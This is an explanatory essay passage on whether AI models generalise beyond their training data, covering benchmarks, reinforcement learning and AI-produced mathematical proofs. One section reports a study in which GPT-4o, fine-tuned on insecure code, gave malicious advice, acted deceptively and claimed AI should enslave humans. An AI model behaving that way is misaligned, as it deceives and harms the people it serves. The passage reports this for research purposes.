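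The result for new pairs of familiar operations is more informative. The models had trained on three of the four possible pairs. On the fourth, they always wrote the correct intermediate string, then continued as if solving a similar problem from training. Zhao and colleagues traced the rare correct answers to strings such as ANAN, on which both operations have the same effect. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings (0.006%) have this property.

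Conversely, models trained on only one order of the two operations gave the right answer to every problem in the other order, but their intermediate strings were wrong. They still applied the operations in the training order, and the final answers were right because the order does not affect the result.

Models had similar trouble with unfamiliar lengths. Those trained only on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to match the training length. They did better when the training data contained texts of varying length.

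Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem that, like the bounds Adcock and colleagues object to, adds a distance between the distributions to the ordinary error. The sum is only an upper limit on the error under the new distribution, so that error can still be small when the distance is large. The proof also treats the trained network as if someone had chosen it before seeing the training data, which makes the limit too optimistic for large networks.

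Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and in two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, that they fine-tuned, or trained further. Small size therefore does not explain the models' poor reasoning, but the training tasks were still extremely narrow. Kang and colleagues' video models did much better on new scenes when their training covered more combinations of objects. Training on only three pairs of operations does little to make a network treat the operations as separate parts, however many weights it has.

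The models quickly learned to handle the missing pair when it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning depends on similar patterns in the training data. It also suggests that the models were already close to the general rule, since so few examples could hardly have taught the task from scratch.

Language models trained on ordinary text are also sensitive to small changes in form. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put single-character typos into 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano writes out its reasoning, which usually suggested that it had detected the typo.

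Web text is full of typos, so for these models the change was probably a density shift, and the experiment does not show how they would handle a new kind of problem. Some typos may also have removed information that the question needed, for example by changing a number. Still, the experiment shows that high accuracy on clean questions can depend on details that most readers would ignore.

### Orbits without gravity

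A model can predict its training data almost perfectly and still fail on a closely related question. Similarly, Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravitation that also answered many other questions.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would take the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions as sequences totalling 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

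They then fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on a planet, with the correct force given at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger experiment on simulated systems, they searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When the researchers applied the same search to a simple model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

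A second test in the same study helps explain the failure. Vafa and colleagues trained models on transcripts of the board game Othello and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The models had learned enough to predict the next move, and their training required little more. What they learned was still useful for other questions. A transformer pretrained on transcripts correctly predicted which player had more pieces on the board 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without this pretraining.

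The orbit model was also small by current standards, so Vafa and colleagues gave a simpler version of the force task to three leading models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without mentioning that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor, though the test covered only five solar systems. The masses are fixed within one solar system, so anyone who guessed that the numbers followed an inverse-square law could have worked out the rest from a single example. That law surely appeared many times in the training text of all three models, but this did not lead them to apply it here.

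Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit model had failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. It had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training inputs so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and checked how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity by linear regression:

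| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A short calculation shows why a network with only two positions would compute the force. If the time step h is small, the next position is approximately

x_(t+1) ≈ 2x_t − x_(t−1) + h² a_t

where a_t is the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force per unit of mass. The network already has the two positions, so the acceleration is the only quantity it still has to work out. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue along it. This gave more accurate long-range predictions, so the training data offered no reason to prefer Newton's method.

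Gradient descent found the force in this experiment only after people who knew that two positions were enough had removed the others. Finding the force in a network's activity is also a weaker result than the one Vafa and colleagues looked for, because a network may contain a quantity without using it for a new task. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that follows Newton's method would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they trained and tested their networks on the same kind of elliptical orbits.

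### Rare programming languages

The training data of leading commercial models are secret, so researchers who want an unfamiliar task have to find one that the data are unlikely to cover. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five esoteric programming languages, which have almost no practical use. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of numbers and change them by one. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning, and a program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play. Each language can express any algorithm, so a problem that can be solved in Python can be solved in all five.

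The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, and a program must pass all six tests for a problem to count as correct. Sharma and Chopra tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them the documentation for each language. For each language, the table shows the highest score any model reached with any of five prompting methods and the number of GitHub projects labelled with that language.

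| Language | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

In esoteric languages, the models solved problems only at the easiest level, which includes tasks such as adding two numbers. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, solving nine of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98 when it could see the output of its programs and revise them up to five times. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by less than one percentage point.

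Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study of languages derived from Python, in which examples helped more. In one of these languages, Pyth, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. The models may have used them to connect the new language to one they already knew.

Underdetermination cannot explain the failures on the esoteric languages, because the prompt contained the rules. The models could solve the problems in a familiar language, since the best of them solved all 80 in Python, but they could not express a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar notation.

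The inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, so it is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. The scores also do not simply rise with the amount of public code. Befunge-98 has far fewer projects than Brainfuck but a higher best score, and Shakespeare has the fewest of all but a higher score than Whitespace. Comparing the models with programmers who had learned each language from the same documentation would help to separate difficulty from novelty.

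The types of error do suggest that exposure matters. Between 70% and 100% of the programs that GPT-5.4 wrote in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare broke the rules of the language and could not run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98 only 15% to 20% did, and more of the failures were programs that ran but gave the wrong output, often because of small slips such as being one position off.

These results support Howard's description of models that are very capable on familiar tasks and suddenly fail on unfamiliar ones. They come from models released by March 2026, so they do not show how the stronger models released since would perform.

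### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet approaches the same problem with his ARC puzzles, which are easy for people. A puzzle in the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with a certain colour. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so wide reading gives little advantage. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, which a high score that came from practising thousands of similar puzzles would not show.

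In May 2025, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to explore the game, find out what the goal is and then reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation reports these results for AI models:

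| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Release, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can see of its earlier moves. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models. Both September scores come from the same model, so the 37-point difference is due to the harness. Part of the apparent inability to learn new games was therefore difficulty keeping track of a long game.

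### New skill or new training data

One of two interpretations of this rise is that the models have become better at working out unfamiliar rules. The games in the official test are not public, so a model cannot simply have memorised their solutions, and a player who explores badly scores low.

On the other interpretation, developers brought this type of task into the training distribution after seeing it. Once a benchmark is published, anyone can write a program that generates thousands of similar puzzles or games, and a company can train a model on them, by reinforcement learning or another method. A high score would then show local generalisation on Chollet's scale, even if every test game were new. The task would also no longer be unknown to the developers, as Chollet requires it to be.

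The results at the release of ARC-AGI-3 give this second interpretation some support. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, but its first score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37%. Whatever it had learned about inferring rules from grids helped it very little in the games. But the games also require exploration and a longer memory, so a model could have a real skill at inferring rules and still do badly in the games.

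Scores at release are also low partly because designers of new benchmarks look for tasks that current models cannot do, and are unlikely to publish a benchmark that models have already mastered. The same caution applies to EsoLang-Bench. Near-zero scores on such tests show that models fail at some easily stated tasks, but not how often they would fail at an arbitrary new one.

Both interpretations could be partly right. The transformer that Lake and Baroni trained on many small languages had practised the general type of task, but it still had to work out what new words meant in each test. A model trained on thousands of games may likewise learn a method of exploration that works in many others. To find out how many, researchers would need tasks that no developer had a reason to train on. The esoteric languages are useful for this because, as Sharma and Chopra point out, they have almost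 no commercial value. If models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 also learned to program in Whitespace from its documentation, targeted training would become a much less plausible explanation.

### Fine-tuning that spreads far

Fine-tuning can also change what a model does on inputs that look nothing like the fine-tuning examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition and compute its inverse.

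The model could have fitted the training documents by memorising each distance separately. It instead linked the unnamed city to Paris, plausibly because it had already learned where Paris was. That single link accounts for all the distances, so it may take a smaller change to the weights than storing them one by one. Treutlein and colleagues found that this kind of inference was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

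In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It produced claims that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

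In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. The misaligned model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give such code to a user who had not asked for it.

These experiments contradict the claim that generalisation stays near the data, if "near" means that the inputs look alike. A request for code and a question about the future of humanity have almost no words in common. The formula for a single training step allows training on one text to affect the model's output on a very different-looking text, because both can depend on the same weights.

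A sceptic can reply that the original training data covered everything involved. The model had read about Paris and plenty of text by and about malicious people, so fine-tuning only had to connect the new examples with something it already contained. This is probably right, but it makes the sceptical claim much harder to test, because "near the data" now means near in the internal features of a pretrained network. Hardly anyone could have used those features to predict that fine-tuning on insecure code would lead a model to talk of enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues call the result surprising.

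Both studies show generalisation in Sutton's broad sense, which was useful in the Paris study and harmful in the code study. A model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged would have fitted Betley and colleagues' examples just as well, but gradient descent produced one that behaved worse in general.

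## Reinforcement learning, search and new results

Betley and colleagues prepared all their examples before fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples during training. It attempts a problem, a checker rewards the attempt if it succeeds, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The updated model then makes different attempts, so the training distribution shifts.

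### Learning from one's own attempts

In the simplest version, the model receives a problem x and produces an answer y. If π_w(y|x) is the probability of this answer with weights w, and r is the reward, the update is

w ← w + η r ∇ ln π_w(y|x)

When the reward is 1, this is the step that ordinary training would take if y were in the training data as the correct answer. When the reward is 0, the weights don't change. Most methods also subtract an average reward, which makes poor answers less likely. This kind of reinforcement learning is still gradient-based training, but the checker determines which of the model's own attempts become training data.

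The loss still constrains the network only where there are data, which is the first premise of the sceptical argument. But the data can now include answers that no person supplied and that the original model would almost never have produced. An input can therefore be far from everything people supplied and still be close to what the model has trained on by the end of training. Lee and colleagues' addition models shifted their own training distribution in a similar way, one digit at a time.

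The clearest case is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. It repeats four steps:

1. A network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays whole games against itself with the moves that the search picks.
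4. Gradient descent trains the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

AlphaZero started from random weights and the rules of each game, trained without human games, and later beat leading programs in chess, shogi and Go. Its first games were close to random, so its later play was far outside the distribution it started with.

Sutton could credit much of this to the search and to the rules, which let the program simulate every move exactly and judge every finished game correctly. But the network also had to generalise, because nearly every position after the opening is new and the search needs useful estimates there. It had to generalise only a little in each round, since the new positions resembled those of the round before.

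### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Mathematics and programming also have automatic checkers, which developers use to train language models by reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the models anything new or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

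1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

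In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several model families, training algorithms and tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models wrote. They concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. They found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, can add new patterns of reasoning.

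This may be because the update rule reinforces only solutions that turn up during training. If a correct solution turns up on average once in ten million attempts, and training makes 100,000 attempts at the problem, there is a 99% chance that it never turns up and so is never reinforced. Training meanwhile makes other methods more likely, which makes rare ones even less likely.

A high pass@k with many attempts can also come from luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the test checks only that number, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts. Without a checker, a user also cannot tell which attempt is right, so the base model's advantage may be of little practical use.

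Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or had used the wrong problems. In 2025 a group at NVIDIA used a method called ProRL to train a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. The DELTA study, also from 2025, used families of artificial coding problems that the base model never solved. The training began by rewarding partly correct programs, which gave the model something to learn from. After a long period of almost no success, it suddenly solved nearly all the problems in some families. What it had learned carried over to problems that recombined those skills, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of solution. OMEGA, a study of mathematics problems, found clear gains on harder problems of a familiar type, limited gains on problems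 that combined separately learned skills, and little or none on problems that needed a new strategy.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues, and credits a curriculum, an ordering of the training problems. An ordering could help by making correct solutions more frequent. If practice on easier problems raises the probability of solving a harder one from one in ten million to one in a thousand, 100,000 attempts produce about 100 correct examples to learn from.

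Taken literally, the claim that a trained model stays within its base model's distribution is trivially true. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so every text has some probability, including every proof that anyone will ever write. Training therefore can't take a model outside the support of its base model. Since this is true even of a network with random weights, it is more useful to ask how many attempts a solution takes.

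### Sampling, checking and further training

If a model writes a new result at its first attempt, the weights alone produced it. The model may instead need many attempts and a checker that picks out the right one. Further training on the attempts the checker accepted can then make similar results likely at the first attempt.

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a correct solution, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 50,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing it at least once. If training on that solution raises its probability to 1 in 10, the model may also start to solve related problems that it could not have solved before with any practical amount of search.

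Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) relies on search. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts. The model's weights do not change, but its proposals improve because they start from better programs. One of its results is a way to multiply certain small matrices with fewer multiplications than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

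Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ERM*, compared such a search directly with training by gradient descent. In one of their tasks, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in ten fixed positions is odd or even. The learner has to discover which positions count. Their search worked as follows:

1. GPT-5 received 100 examples with their answers and wrote a short Python program to explain them.
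2. The researchers ran the program on those examples and on 100 others.
3. They repeated this up to five times, stopped if a program made no errors on the second set, and otherwise kept the best one.

The comparison model was a transformer with about 1.4 billion weights, trained from scratch on 200 examples. It fitted all 200 exactly. The table shows accuracy on new inputs of 100 symbols, the same length as in training.

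| Task | Trained transformer | Program from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones in ten positions | 50.3% | 100% |
| Recognising palindromes | 49.2% | 100% |
| Recognising primes | 90.3% | 100% |
| Recognising primes, when the other numbers also end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 58.8% | 100% |
| Checking nested brackets of two kinds | 51.4% | 80.1% |
| Odd or even output of SHA-256, a cryptographic function | 49.8% | 50.1% |

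The transformer's 90.3% accuracy on primes mostly reflects a shortcut. A multi-digit number that ends in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 is never prime, and this rule alone gives about 80% accuracy on a test with half primes and half non-primes. When the last digit no longer separated the two groups, the transformer's accuracy fell to 58.8%.

Even with 100,000 training examples, a smaller transformer did no better than chance on the ten-position task. Singhal and colleagues also fine-tuned existing language models on 200 examples. In a separate test, they put 200 examples in the prompt of a model with about 30 billion weights and asked it directly for the next answer. Both approaches stayed near chance on the tasks that depend on the whole input.

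The failure on the ten-position task comes from the difficulty of finding the right positions, even though a small number of examples is almost certain to identify them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits is below 1 in 60,000. But any two different choices give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with nine of the ten positions right scores no better than a random one, and gradient descent gets almost no signal that it is close. Singhal and colleagues prove that, when any set of positions in an n-symbol input may count, a version of SGD that changes one weight at a time needs a number of steps that grows like 2^n.

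GPT-5 could avoid this obstacle because it had learned other methods. In a published trace of its reasoning on the ten-position task, it tried simple rules, then treated the examples as a system of linear equations and solved it. For primes, it progressed from rules about the last digit to the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm in number theory. Both methods were already known. GPT-5 also failed on SHA-256, where no known method gives a hint, although a short program can compute the function.

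The experiment therefore shows a weakness of gradient descent on one kind of problem, but it does not show learning without gradient descent, because GPT-5 was itself trained with gradient descent. The comparison is also unequal, since GPT-5 had been trained on a vast amount of text and the transformers trained from scratch had not.

If the checker finds no errors in one of at most five programs on the 100 examples that GPT-5 did not see, that program's error rate is below 4.6% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to new inputs from the same distribution. One test went beyond that distribution, with training inputs of ten symbols and test inputs of up to 100. The transformers' accuracy fell to chance. GPT-5 wrote programs that worked at any length for two of the three tasks, but not for recognising palindromes.

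### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof without already knowing the answer, so researchers can apply the same combination of proposals and a checker to problems that nobody has solved. It is hard to judge models by their successes alone, because companies rarely disclose how many problems their models attempted. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore introduced a fixed set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It has one attempt, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no internet access.

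A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give the results of all attempts together:

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
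| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 |

Repeated attempts raised the total from two to five and cost over $220,000. But the 172 failures show that most of these conjectures would have needed many more attempts or larger budgets, if the model could resolve them at all. In some cases, a model may have found an argument but failed to write it in Lean.

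Conjecture 1 illustrates the difficulty of the problems. It concerns sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, the second of which has a smaller largest number. In 1931 Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in such a set of n numbers, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best known construction, it was about 0.22 × 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by using a sequence of matrices to build sets whose largest number falls below any fixed fraction of 2^n. The cheaper of its two disproofs cost $405, which was too much for the result to count towards the score of two.

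In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. By the end of the month, people and models together had solved 17 of Epoch AI's 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits many of these solutions to the OpenAI release.

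More than half of OpenAI's main results still lacked a Lean proof in late November. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still unchecked.

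A Lean proof proves only the statement written in the file, so someone has to check that it is the intended problem. A written proof can also differ from the Lean version. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution of a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, but not by the argument in the paper.

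A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was checked more thoroughly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. In early December, the mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

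### Whether a new proof goes beyond the training distribution

A model cannot have copied the solution to a problem that was really open, but people have been wrong about which problems were open. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how OpenAI researchers announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, when it had only found published solutions that Bloom's website had missed. This mistake is less likely with Epoch AI's conjectures, because most of them had received decades of attention.

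A sceptic can say that a model which has not copied a proof has still only recombined known techniques. Several of the most famous results fit this description:

- An OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s.
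- Alpöge's proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the result largely a victory of human mathematics, as 72news.ru (2026) relays from the Financial Times.
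- OpenAI had announced ten results by Astra in August 2026. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Other results seem to depart further from earlier work. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 contain three different arguments. That would be odd if the model were following one remembered text.

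Whether recombination counts against a model depends on the size of the parts. Every Lean proof combines a few axioms and rules of inference, so at that level all mathematics, including human mathematics, is recombination. The description is more informative at the level of whole techniques, but Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even experts need time to distinguish a new idea from a repackaged one, and that a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Recombination can also produce outputs outside the support of the training data, as the experiments with shapes and colours showed. The hard part of a proof is usually choosing which of the countless combinations to try.

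These proofs are hard to explain if gradient descent produces only interpolation between known answers. They also meet one of Chollet's conditions, since the developers did not know the solutions either. But they are much weaker evidence that a model is reliable on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI published no result for about nine in ten of the problems posed to its model. In mathematics, a checker can reject a wrong proof. Most other work has no such checker, and a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question may look just like a right one.

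Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the success came from the weights, from search or from further training. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of its proofs, and Sutherland has asked it to release the problems the model failed to solve. A more direct test of novelty would be to train a model only on mathematics written before a certain year and see whether it finds a technique that people invented later.
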